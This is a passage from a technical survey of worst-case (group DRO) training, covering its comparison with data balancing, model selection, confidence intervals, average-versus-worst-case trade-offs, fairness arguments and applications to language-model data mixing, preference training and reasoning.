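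MultiNLI is the exception, where group DRO leads by at least 8 points in both sets of experiments. Without MultiNLI, the averages from Idrissi and colleagues are 81.3% for balanced batches, 82.2% for the balanced subset and 81.3% for group DRO. They suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the misleading words occur in only about 7% of the sentence pairs. A balanced subset keeps 4% of the training data, while group DRO can use intermediate weights.

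The balanced subset was also about eight times as fast per pass as group DRO and depended much less on regularisation. Restricting the choice to weakly regularised models lowered its average worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for balanced batches and 10.3 for group DRO. This fits the theory, because discarding examples, unlike reweighting them, changes what the model has to fit.

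Later comparisons have also been mixed. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found improvements for only some types of shift between groups. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) made ordinary training competitive with group DRO by rescaling the model's output for each class after training. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a stronger version of ordinary training with no special objective raised worst-group accuracy by at least five points on six of nine datasets.

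Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared how well different methods use very little data to correct image classifiers that already rely on a misleading clue. The most consistent method added new training images, altered just enough to change the classifier's decision. Group DRO can only reweight the few rare examples already in the dataset. Deliberate corruption avoids this shortage because every clean image can be used to create an example of each corruption.

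In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard worst-case training lowered the average group loss, but it also lowered the two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 2.1 and 1.4 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A version with more stable weights improved both scores by 1.1 points. So some of the disappointing results may come from how the weights change rather than from the objective.

Fixing the weights in advance also has a theoretical problem. For convex losses, finding the right weights means solving the dual problem, and for non-convex losses the right weights may not exist. In an example from Sagawa and colleagues, the minimax solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted sum leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

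For corrupted copies of the same images, ordinary training on the pooled data is already balanced. The relevant comparison is therefore between balanced batches and group DRO, and the large gains over ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA are mostly irrelevant here. Learned weights can still help a lot, as they did on MultiNLI, but Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference on the other three datasets. Anyone using worst-case training should also train an equally weighted model, tune it with the same effort, and compare the two on new data.

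### Splitting the data and choosing a model

The trainer should divide the clean images into training, validation and test sets before applying the corruptions. Otherwise the test set could contain a noisy copy of an image whose shrunken copy was in the training set, and the test loss would be too low. Applying every corruption to the validation and test images then gives m validation sets and m test sets.

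The trainer should use the validation sets to choose the regularisation, step sizes, stopping time and checkpoint that give the lowest *worst-case* validation loss, or the lowest worst-case excess loss if that was the training objective. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and by 10.4 to 24.4 points across all the methods. The difference is probably smaller for datasets of equal size, because the averages in their experiments mainly reflected the large groups.

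If the group labels are missing, as they may be for images collected from users, accuracy on the worst class is a reasonable substitute for worst-group accuracy when choosing a model. Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy can have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct), so both are worth measuring.

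Small validation sets make this choice unreliable, as Delzer and Bender found with rare groups. With 20 validation images and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the model that looks best may just be lucky. Large sets reduce this problem but don't remove it, since the lowest of 100 validation losses still tends to be lower than that model's true loss. The final figures therefore have to come from test images that weren't used to make the choice.

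### A confidence interval for the worst case

The highest of several measured error rates tends to overestimate the highest true error rate. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on each of four datasets, and we test it on a different set of 1,000 images from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and the highest of the four will be about 11% on average. Using corrupted copies of the same test images makes the four rates rise and fall together, which reduces this bias.

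A confidence interval for the worst case needs a correction for the number of datasets at its lower end but not at its upper end. For a 95% interval, we first calculate an upper limit for each dataset that is too low at most 2.5% of the time, and take the highest of these limits. This is at least as high as the limit for the dataset with the highest true error, so it is also too low at most 2.5% of the time. For the lower end, we take the highest of the lower limits, but if the limit for any dataset is too high, the result could be above the true worst case. We therefore calculate each of the four lower limits so that it is too high at most 2.5%/4 = 0.625% of the time.

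For example, with 2,000 test images per dataset and the usual normal approximation:

| Dataset | Measured error | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.2% |

The interval for the worst-case error is 6.5% to 9.2%. It is valid even if the datasets share the same clean images, because the four measurements don't need to be independent. To claim that *every* dataset's error is below its own upper limit, we would have to correct the upper limits too. When there are very few errors, exact binomial limits are better than the normal approximation.

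At an error rate of 5%, an interval of plus or minus one point requires about 1,800 images per dataset, and plus or minus half a point requires about 7,300. Estimating cross-entropy can require more images if the model makes confident mistakes.

A difference between two models is easier to detect if both classify the same images. Suppose their error rates on dataset 4 are 8% and 7%, with 40 images that only the first gets wrong and 20 that only the second gets wrong. The standard error of the difference is 0.39 points, compared with 0.83 if the models had used separate test sets, so the one-point difference is 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.2. Errors that both models make cancel in the difference, which is also why a reference classifier is useful when labels are noisy.

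These intervals describe one trained network. A comparison between training methods also has to account for variation between runs, which can be larger. Idrissi and colleagues' five runs of group DRO on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

### Corruptions held out of training

Good results on new images with the listed corruptions are only weak evidence that the model will do well on other corruptions. Yang and colleagues treat attributes missing from the training data as a separate kind of shift, one that requires the model to learn features that remain useful when the attribute changes. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives conditions under which a group left off the list has a higher loss with group DRO than with ordinary training, as happened with the fourth loss in the toy case.

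To test whether worst-case training helps on corruptions that nobody anticipated, the trainer can leave out one corruption at a time, train on the other m − 1 and measure the loss on the missing one. With four corruptions this takes four extra training runs, or eight if the equally weighted model gets the same test. If worst-case training does consistently worse than equal weighting on the missing corruption, its advantage on the full list may not carry over to new corruptions.

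It also makes sense to reserve a few corruptions for the final test, including combinations such as noise on a shrunken image and stronger versions of the listed ones. Real images from the intended cameras are even better, if the trainer can get labels for them. The trainer should not use these reserved datasets to choose the model. If the trainer adds one to the training list after the test, the next test will need a different one.

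## Setting the balance between worst-case and average loss

Average training and minimax training are the two ends of a range, and a trainer can choose any point between them. A compromise is often worthwhile because, starting from average training, the first reductions in worst-case loss increase average loss the least.

### The frontier

Each model has an average loss and a worst-case loss. A model is on the frontier if no other attainable model improves one of these numbers without worsening the other. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) describes minimising the average loss as utilitarian and minimising the worst-case loss as egalitarian, and also studies objectives between the two.

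In the toy case, the frontier consists of the models with θ between 1/3 and 1/2. On this range the average loss is (θ − 1/3)² + 0.322 and the worst-case loss is (1 − θ)² + 0.1. If we allow an average loss of at most 0.33, then (θ − 1/3)² can be at most 0.0078, so the worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0.42.

| θ | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| 0.42 | 0.330 | 0.435 |
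| 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Letting the average loss rise by 0.008 lowers the worst-case loss by 0.110. This is more than half of the full reduction of 0.194, which requires the average loss to rise by 0.028.

Near the start of the frontier, a small increase in average loss can give a much larger drop in worst-case loss. The gradient of the average loss is zero at its minimum, so a small step of size s raises the average by an amount proportional to s². The same step can lower the highest loss by an amount proportional to s. This holds for any smooth losses, as long as one dataset clearly has the highest loss at that minimum and its gradient isn't zero there. In the toy case, the worst-case loss falls by about 6.6 units per unit increase in average loss at θ = 0.42, but by only 3 at θ = 1/2.

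The frontier is a single point when one model minimises both the average and the worst-case loss. This happens if all the losses have the same minimiser, which was nearly true of the digit network that fitted all four datasets. It can also happen when the datasets conflict. If we delete the near-duplicate L_2, L_1 and L_3 still have different minimisers, but the average and the maximum are both lowest at θ = 1/2.

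The fairness literature often uses a frontier with one axis per group. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model lowers one of the m losses without raising another. Every model on the average/worst-case frontier is Pareto-efficient, since a model that lowered one loss and raised none would have a lower average and no higher maximum.

A minimax solution may not be Pareto-efficient. For example, if L_1 = θ_1² and L_2 = θ_2² + 1, the lowest worst-case loss is 1, reached when θ_2 = 0 and θ_1 is anywhere between −1 and 1. Choosing θ_1 = 1 instead of 0 raises L_1 from 0 to 1 without lowering L_2. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) states that minimax solutions are Pareto-efficient whenever the losses are convex. Both losses in this example are convex, so the claim is true only in the weaker sense that no model lowers every loss at once. If the losses are strongly convex, the full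 claim holds because the minimax solution is unique.

There are two easy ways to break such ties. One is to put a tiny weight on the average loss. The other is to choose the tied solution whose second-worst group does best, then compare the third-worst groups if a tie remains, and so on. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) describes this second method for a related objective.

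The most direct way to choose a point on the frontier is to minimise (1 − β) times the average loss plus β times the worst-case loss. Setting β = 1/2 doesn't necessarily give a solution halfway between the one that minimises average loss and the minimax solution. In the toy case, the solution is θ = 1/3 + 2β/3 for β up to 1/4, and any larger β gives the minimax solution, θ = 1/2.

### Pulling the weights towards uniform

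The quadratic penalty that Wang and colleagues add to the weighted problem also sets a balance. For each θ, the objective is the maximum over w of

w_1 L_1(θ) + … + w_m L_m(θ) − (γ/2)((w_1 − 1/m)² + … + (w_m − 1/m)²).

As γ approaches zero this becomes the worst-case loss, and as γ grows it becomes the average. In between, if A is the average loss and no weight has reached zero, the best weights are

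w_i = 1/m + (L_i − A)/γ,

and the objective equals

A + ((L_1 − A)² + … + (L_m − A)²)/(2γ).

The trainer minimises the average loss plus a penalty for differences between the losses. A penalty like this could normally favour raising the loss on the easy datasets, but here the weights on the losses are never negative, so raising a loss can never lower the objective.

In the toy case the solution is θ = (γ + 2)/(3γ + 4), and γ = 1.19 gives θ = 0.42. The right value of γ depends on the scale of the losses. If every loss doubles, γ must also double to give the same model.

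Qian and colleagues use a penalty to pull the weights towards a chosen set q, which doesn't have to be uniform. They want to stop an outlying dataset from taking all the weight, and to let a company give more weight to customers with larger budgets. A very strong penalty leads to an average loss weighted by q.

Experiments with the uniform version used two pairs of datasets. For photographs of cats and dogs from two collections, equal weights gave test accuracies of 88.5% and 89.9%, and learned weights gave 89.4% on both. For digits, learned weights raised accuracy on house numbers from 91.3% to 92.1% and lowered accuracy on handwriting from 98.7% to 98.1%. Weakening the penalty brought the two losses closer together, as the formula predicts.

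### Tilting the losses

Exponential tilting replaces the average with

(1/τ) · ln((exp(τL_1) + … + exp(τL_m))/m).

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) studies this objective mainly for the losses of individual examples. The objective approaches the average loss as τ approaches zero and the maximum loss as τ goes to infinity. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the m losses, with weights proportional to exp(τL_i). These are the multiplicative weights used in training, except that they depend only on the current losses rather than on running totals.

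Tilting also penalises uneven weights, since it gives the same objective as subtracting 1/τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from uniform, which is the sum of w_i ln(m w_i). In the toy case, τ = 2.4 gives θ = 0.42.

The tilted loss is below the maximum by at most (ln m)/τ. With four datasets, τ must be about 139 to guarantee a difference of at most 0.01. The objective then bends sharply where two losses are nearly equal, so training needs small steps. The tilted loss is easier to optimise with a moderate τ, and it is strongly convex if the individual losses are.

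A negative τ reduces the influence of high losses, which helps with wrong labels. When 40% of the training labels in a set of small photographs were random, a negative tilt raised test accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. Li and colleagues' method can also combine both signs. A trainer could use a negative tilt across the examples in each dataset, to discount mislabelled images, and a positive tilt across the m datasets. Like trimming, the negative tilt would also discount images that are hard but correctly labelled.

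### Averaging the worst part

A tail average is the mean of the highest fraction α of the losses. Its formula is

min over c of c + (max(L_1 − c, 0) + … + max(L_m − c, 0))/(αm).

When αm is a whole number k, this is the average of the k highest losses described earlier. The formula also allows αm to fall between whole numbers. With α = 1 it gives the ordinary average, and with α at or below 1/m it gives the maximum.

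The tail average caps every weight at 1/(αm), so it equals the model's highest loss over all mixtures in which no single corruption makes up more than that share of the inputs. Someone who is sure that no corruption will exceed 42% of the inputs can set 1/(αm) = 0.42, so α = 0.79 for three datasets. In the toy case, this gives θ = 0.42.

Minimising the loss on the worst fraction of *examples* is a different objective. It focuses on hard images in whichever dataset they occur, and may largely ignore a corruption that causes a moderately high loss on every image, because few of those images would be among the worst.

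### Ignoring the rarest failures

Probabilistic robustness balances average and worst-case performance over the possible changes to a single image. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to it. The trainer chooses a distribution of random changes and a tolerance ρ. The loss on an image is then the smallest number u for which

probability(loss after a random change > u) ≤ ρ.

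Training minimises the mean of this number over the images. With ρ = 0, the number is the worst loss over all changes with nonzero probability, as in adversarial training. With ρ = 1/2, it is the median loss, which describes typical performance but may differ from the average.

In the earlier example where 1% of the permitted warps fool the model on every image, setting ρ = 0.01 excludes those warps. This is reasonable if the warps come from unsteady hands, but unsafe if an attacker can search for the 1%.

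A quantile does not depend on how large the excluded losses are, so a loss of 2 and a loss of 200 have the same effect if both fall in the excluded 1%. The mean of the worst 1% does depend on their size and is never below the quantile, so minimising it is more cautious. Another chapter of the thesis uses quantiles across whole datasets, which makes sense when there are many datasets. With four equally likely corruptions, a tolerance of 25% would exclude the worst one entirely.

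### Capping the average

The constrained form makes it possible to set the balance in units of loss. If A_min is the lowest attainable average loss, the problem is

minimise t over θ and t, subject to L_i(θ) ≤ t for every i and
(L_1(θ) + … + L_m(θ))/m ≤ (1 + ε) · A_min.

With ε = 0, only models with the lowest average loss remain, and a large enough ε gives the minimax solution. The cap of 0.33 in the toy example corresponds to ε = 2.4%.

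Training gives dataset i a weight proportional to λ_i + μ/m, where μ is the multiplier of the cap, so every dataset keeps some weight. In the toy case, μ = 6.6, the exchange rate found above, and the rescaled weights are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

| Control | Average training | Minimax training | Setting for θ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight β on the worst-case loss | β = 0 | β = 1 (here 1/4 is enough) | 0.13 |
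| Quadratic penalty γ | γ → ∞ | γ → 0 | 1.19 |
| Tilt τ | τ → 0 | τ → ∞ | 2.4 |
| Tail fraction α | α = 1 | α ≤ 1/m | 0.79 |
| Cap on the average | A_min = 0.322 | 0.35 or more | 0.33 |

All five controls trace the same frontier here because the model has only one parameter. With more parameters, the quadratic penalty, tilting and tail averages also depend on losses below the maximum, so they can give points slightly off the frontier. Minimising the worst-case loss under a cap on the average loss always gives a frontier point, apart from ties.

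For non-convex losses, a cap can also select models that no β would. Suppose the available models have average and worst-case losses of (0.30, 0.60), (0.36, 0.50) and (0.40, 0.35). The second model never has the lowest weighted sum, but a cap of 0.37 on the average loss selects it. If mixtures are acceptable, using the first model 40% of the time and the third 60% is better still, with an average loss of 0.36 and a worst-case loss of at most 0.45.

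### A worked case: choosing system prompts

*Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such a cap to choose system prompts for language models. A prompt that works well on average can still lead to poor answers for some phrasings of the same question.

The experiment used 60 medical and 60 consumer-finance questions, each written in 24 versions. The finance versions varied the language (English or Chinese), the asker's apparent financial literacy and wealth, and whether the question was direct, confused or based on a misconception. Another language model scored each answer for diluted information, completeness and usefulness for taking action. Lower scores were better. Scoring the 24 versions on three metrics gave 72 losses.

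Each subject had 55 candidate prompts, with 11 general aims each worded five ways. Xu and colleagues ran every prompt on five language models, giving ten combinations of model and subject. They then used a linear programme to find the mixture of prompts with the lowest worst-case loss, requiring the average loss to be within 0.5% of the best single prompt's. They used 20 questions per subject to choose the mixture and the other 40 to test it.

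The mixtures used two to six prompts for the medical questions and three or four for finance. In one medical case with two prompts, one was better on dilution and completeness and the other on usefulness. The reductions in loss on the test questions, averaged over the ten combinations, were:

| Compared with | Average of all 72 | Average of the worst 18 | Single worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with the lowest average | 0.002 (4 of 10) | 0.029 (10 of 10) | 0.036 (8 of 10) |
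| Single prompt with the lowest worst case | 0.018 (8 of 10) | 0.036 (10 of 10) | 0.034 (8 of 10) |
| Single prompt chosen by the tail of individual answers | 0.010 (5 of 10) | 0.051 (10 of 10) | 0.063 (9 of 10) |

The numbers in brackets are counts of the combinations in which the mixture did better. The improvement in the worst quarter was statistically significant against all three alternatives, but the improvement in the single worst score, which the programme minimised, was significant only against the third.

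These gains are small compared with the benefit of using any good prompt. Relative to no system prompt, the mixtures lowered the worst score by an average of 13.7%, while the single prompt with the lowest average score lowered it by 12.2%.

Most of the worst-case improvement also didn't carry over to new questions. The mixtures beat the lowest-average prompt's worst score by 0.138 on the 20 questions used for selection, but by only 0.036 on the test questions. The maximum of 72 noisy averages is easy to overfit. The cap didn't hold exactly either, and the average test loss ranged from 1.8% below to 1.6% above that of the lowest-average prompt.

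Noise may also explain part of the gain in the worst quarter. A mixture's scores are less noisy because each one averages over several prompts, so noise inflates its highest scores less. A mixture could look better in the worst quarter even if its prompts had no complementary strengths. Comparing it with a random mixture of equally good prompts would help separate the effect of averaging from that of complementary strengths.

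This study's results do support the cap itself. On the selection questions, removing it lowered the worst score by a further 0.057 on average. On the test questions, that advantage disappeared, and the uncapped mixtures had an average loss 0.024 higher than the capped ones.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means making a better-served group worse off without making any other group better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that methods which require equal performance often do this by accident.

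The main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in black patients than in white patients. Its developers first flag more black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, any further change would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the only way to equalise the detection rates is then to miss more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

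Minimax training doesn't require equal losses, so it avoids this failure. In the toy case with a constant of 1.6 in L_3, the minimax solution is θ = 1, where the losses are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.6. Requiring all three to be equal would move θ to 1.25 and raise every loss to 1.6625. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) likewise describes minimax fairness as increasing harm to other groups only when necessary. When several solutions tie for the lowest worst-case loss, this is guaranteed only if the trainer breaks the tie properly.

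It is harder to decide how much the other groups should give up when that does help the worst-off group. Han and colleagues identify minimax training with a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to the worst-off and allows inequality as long as it benefits them. Strict minimax also has practical advantages. Nobody has to decide how much loss in one group is acceptable for a given improvement in another, a small group counts as much as a large one, and the guarantee covers every mixture of the groups.

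The obvious objection to strict minimax is that it accepts any increase in the other losses if this lowers the largest one, however slightly. With a constant of 1.1 in L_3, it raised two losses by 0.19 each to lower the third by 0.01. Many philosophers instead hold that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but not infinitely more. Tilting treats losses in this way, because it minimises a sum of exponentials in which the same reduction counts for more when the loss is higher. Its drawback is that somebody must choose τ.

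A second alternative is to require good enough performance for every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate, such as a minimum share of cancers detected. On census data, requiring equal rates of positive decisions for men and women lowered the men's rate. Requiring a minimum rate instead raised the women's rate until it matched the men's, but reduced accuracy more. *Resource-constrained Fairness* raises the problem of limited places. If being selected is the benefit, selecting everyone would maximise it, but a hospital with a fixed number of scans can't scan everyone.

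For losses, the equivalent is to minimise the average subject to L_i ≤ c for every dataset. This suits a practitioner who knows what loss is acceptable, though there may be no model that meets this limit on every dataset.

Han and colleagues object to comparing losses in absolute units at all. They measure the share of the possible improvement that a group receives, starting from a simple baseline such as always predicting the mean:

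(baseline loss − model's loss)/(baseline loss − lowest attainable loss).

In one example, a model predicts income from age in North Dakota, where the possible improvement over using no model was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest excess loss gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, which left white workers worse off than with no model. Maximising the smaller of the two groups' percentages gave both 57%. This second criterion provably never leaves a group worse off than the baseline.

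That guarantee is valuable, but equal shares can raise one group's loss by more than they lower the other's. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, moving from the first solution to the second lowers the white workers' loss by about 1.3 units and raises the non-white workers' loss by about 2.5. The formula can also be unreliable for corrupted images. A nearly unreadable dataset offers almost no possible improvement, so the formula divides by a tiny number and small estimation errors can determine the result.

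Deliberate levelling down has defenders in some situations. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a county in Oregon that stopped issuing all marriage licences while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. They also accept it for some scarce goods, such as college sports funding. They think these arguments rarely apply to prediction, because missing one patient's cancer doesn't help to find another's. However, a small network's capacity can be scarce. If serving one group better requires serving another worse, the sacrifice isn't levelling down by their definition, and the question is again how much one group's loss should be allowed to rise to reduce another's.

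The strength of the fairness argument for minimax training on corrupted data depends on who sends the data. If customers with cheap cameras send all the noisy images, trading off loss between datasets also means trading off loss between people. If everyone sends a similar mix, each person's expected loss is a weighted average of the losses on the datasets, and the fairness argument largely disappears.

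### Choosing and reporting a point

The trainer can map the frontier without a new training run for every point by taking the checkpoints saved during average and minimax training, measuring their losses on validation data, and solving the linear programme for mixtures with several caps on the average loss. Each solution needs at most m + 1 models, one more than before because the cap adds a constraint. The resulting curve is the frontier only for mixtures of these checkpoints, so further training might improve on it.

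The choice should then depend on what the trainer knows about future inputs. In the toy case, the compromise at θ = 0.42 has losses of 0.278, 0.278 and 0.435. It beats both the average-trained and the minimax model when changed backgrounds make up between 38% and 46% of the inputs. Average training is better below that range and minimax training above it. If the trainer knows only an upper limit on each corruption's share, the tail average turns that limit directly into an objective. If a manager can say how much average performance the company will give up, a cap is easier to explain than a value of γ or τ.

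With limited data, the trained model won't exactly match the chosen target. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse this for linear models that serve two groups. A weight between 0 and 1 on the first group's error sets the target. Estimation error always raises the weighted loss above the target's, but it can raise one group's error and lower the other's. The model may then balance the groups differently from how the designer intended, so the measured losses matter more than the setting.

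Fallah and colleagues also show where extra data helps most. If the groups are similar, the designer should collect more from those with a larger weight, noisier outcomes or more variable inputs. If the relation between inputs and outcomes differs greatly between groups and the distribution of inputs is unknown, the sample sizes should be closer to equal. Their error bound for the whole frontier shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so neighbouring points may be impossible to tell apart on a small dataset.

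A report should give all m losses for the chosen, average-trained and minimax models. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting only the difference between groups, because a smaller difference can mean that one group gained or that another lost. For the toy compromise, the three losses show that, relative to average training, the loss on the third dataset fell by 0.110 and the losses on the other two rose by 0.067 each. The report should also state the cap or other setting, and whether the trainer chose it before seeing the test results.

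## Worst-case training of language models

The system-prompt study left the language models themselves unchanged, but researchers have also used the minimax objective to train them. The m losses come from different groups of data at each stage of training:

| Stage | One group | Its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | A source, such as web pages or books | Cross-entropy on the next word or part of a word |
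| Preference training | Annotators from one country or community | How badly the model predicts which answers they prefer |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems of similar difficulty | A training loss based on which of the model's solutions are correct |
| Distillation | A subject area with its own teacher model | The difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions |

Corrupted copies of the same images have a lot in common, but the groups used in worst-case training of language models contain entirely different data. Their noise levels and scales can differ widely, so how the trainer compares their losses matters more than it does for corrupted copies.

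### Choosing the text for pretraining

The developer of a language model has to decide how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used worst-case training of a small model to make this decision for a large one. Their main experiment used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and had three steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile's default mixture.
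2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, to minimise the worst-case excess loss over the 22 sources, using the reference model's losses in place of the lowest attainable ones. Update the sources' weights multiplicatively, and average them over all the steps at the end.
3. Discard the proxy, sample text in proportion to the averaged weights, and train a model with 8 billion parameters on it in the ordinary way.

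The two small models took 8% as much computation as the large one. The new mixture contained 61% general web pages instead of 11%, and the share of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Even so, the large model's loss was lower on all 22 sources than with the default mixture. The worst-case loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46 and the average from 1.64 to 1.40. The model reached the same accuracy after 75,000 training steps as it did after 200,000 with the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random sources need few examples, so more of the training can use text that helps on all sources.

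The proxy, which is the model that worst-case training actually produces, did less well. Xie and colleagues compared it with ordinary models of the same size:

| Training | Worst-case loss, 280 million parameters | Average loss | Worst-case loss, 1 billion parameters | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Worst-case (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
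| Ordinary, new mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 1.83 |

At the larger size, worst-case training gave a higher worst-case loss than ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy sampled all the sources equally and weighted their losses, while the final model sampled text in proportion to the weights. The earlier comparison of batches supports this, since weighting the losses makes the sampling variance about 8.5 times as high as splitting each batch by weight, given the mixture above and equal variation within every source. But the difference in sampling doesn't explain why the gap grew with model size.

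It is also unclear what the averaged weights mean. Słowik and Bottou's result on constants implies that a model that minimises a weighted sum of the losses also solves the minimax problem whose constants are its own losses. The reference model is trained to minimise such a sum, weighted by the default mixture. With perfect training and convex losses, the proxy could therefore do no better than match the reference model, and the default mixture would already be a valid answer. In the toy case, a reference model trained on equal weights has θ = 1/3, and the procedure returns equal weights.

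Any useful change in the mixture must therefore come from departures from this ideal, such as sources that the proxy is slow to learn. Consistent with this, the weights changed mostly early in training, and the 1-billion-parameter proxy increased the weight of a different collection of web text the most. Xie and colleagues also tried the proxy's raw loss instead of the excess loss, which gave lower average accuracy in a test with 280-million-parameter models.

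If this explanation is right, the choice of reference mixture should matter a lot, and a later test found that it did. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compared two DoReMi mixtures with that of OLMo, an open language model. One used a reference mixture in proportion to the size of the sources, and the other a uniform one. At the largest computing budget, the losses on five sets of test tasks were:

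| Test tasks | OLMo mixture | DoReMi, proportional reference | DoReMi, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.96 |
| Translation (Flores) | 2.55 | 2.54 | 6.02 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 1.18 | 1.47 | 2.42 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 1.02 | 1.20 | 3.74 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.45 | 1.51 | 1.77 |

The better DoReMi mixture did worse than OLMo's on four of the five sets. It did better on translation at every budget, but its lead shrank from 0.62 at the smallest budget to 0.01 at the largest. These losses were measured on test tasks rather than on the training sources, so they don't directly test the worst-case claim, but they do show that DoReMi can produce a very poor mixture from a poor reference. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) still used DoReMi as a baseline, alongside a method that trains models on many sampled mixtures and predicts the best one by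 regression.

### Groups of annotators

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the one they chose. If most of the annotators come from one group, the model mainly learns that group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises the highest loss among the groups.

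Let h be the increase, since the start of preference training, in the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A common loss is ln(1 + exp(−βh)), where β sets the scale. It starts at ln 2, or 0.69, and falls as the model learns to favour the chosen answer. Ramesh and colleagues also use a squared loss, (h − 1/(2β))², which trains the model towards a fixed margin between the answers instead of an ever larger one.

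The prompt also names the group, so one model can learn to answer the same question differently for people in Egypt and in Japan. The groups share the model's limited capacity, but the model doesn't have to give them all the same answer.

The training algorithm is similar to that of Sagawa and colleagues. It draws groups in proportion to their size and compensates by dividing each loss by the group's share of the data. If it trains only the last layer of the network, the losses are convex, and the error bound again falls as 1/√T.

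The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The chosen answer was the most popular one in the country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. Over five runs, the group-robust version of the squared loss lowered worst-group loss and raised worst-group accuracy compared with the ordinary version. It also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

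The two groups that received the largest weights were already behind before preference training began. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, they are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so balancing the groups by size would have reduced its influence.

Ramesh and colleagues used simulations with two groups to test balancing, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, balancing achieved most of the benefit of group-robust training. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, balancing had no effect, but group-robust training still lowered the worst-group loss. Ramesh and colleagues expect group-robust training to have no significant advantage when the groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

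The worst case can also be taken over single examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying a tilted loss to safety training against adversarial prompts.

### Levels of difficulty in reinforcement learning

A language model can learn to reason by writing several solutions to a maths problem and getting a reward for each correct one. The standard method compares each reward with the average for the same problem, then makes the better solutions more likely. It samples problems uniformly and generates the same number of solutions for each. (Papers abbreviate this method, group relative policy optimisation, to GRPO. Ramesh and colleagues use the same initials for their unrelated method.)

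In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort the problems into ten groups by how often at least one of the model's eight solutions has recently been correct. Problems with a success rate below 10% form the first group, those from 10% to 20% the second, and so on. A problem moves to another group when its success rate crosses a boundary by a set margin.

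Two changes to the standard method were tested separately. The first gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with a moving average of its loss, and multiplies the group's contribution to the gradient by that weight. The second leaves these weights unchanged and varies the number of solutions per problem between 2 and 12, keeping the average at 4.

They trained the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-Base on about 14,100 maths problems. The only baseline in the main comparison was the standard method with uniform sampling. The table gives the share of test problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts, at each run's best checkpoint:

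| Parameters | Standard method | Weighted groups | Varying number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Both methods gained about 6 percentage points on average. Single-attempt accuracy, averaged across the benchmarks, rose by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only for a smaller experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was 33.9% with the standard method, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with their own weighting. This is the paper's best evidence that weighting helps the worst group. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while theirs spread it over about 24.

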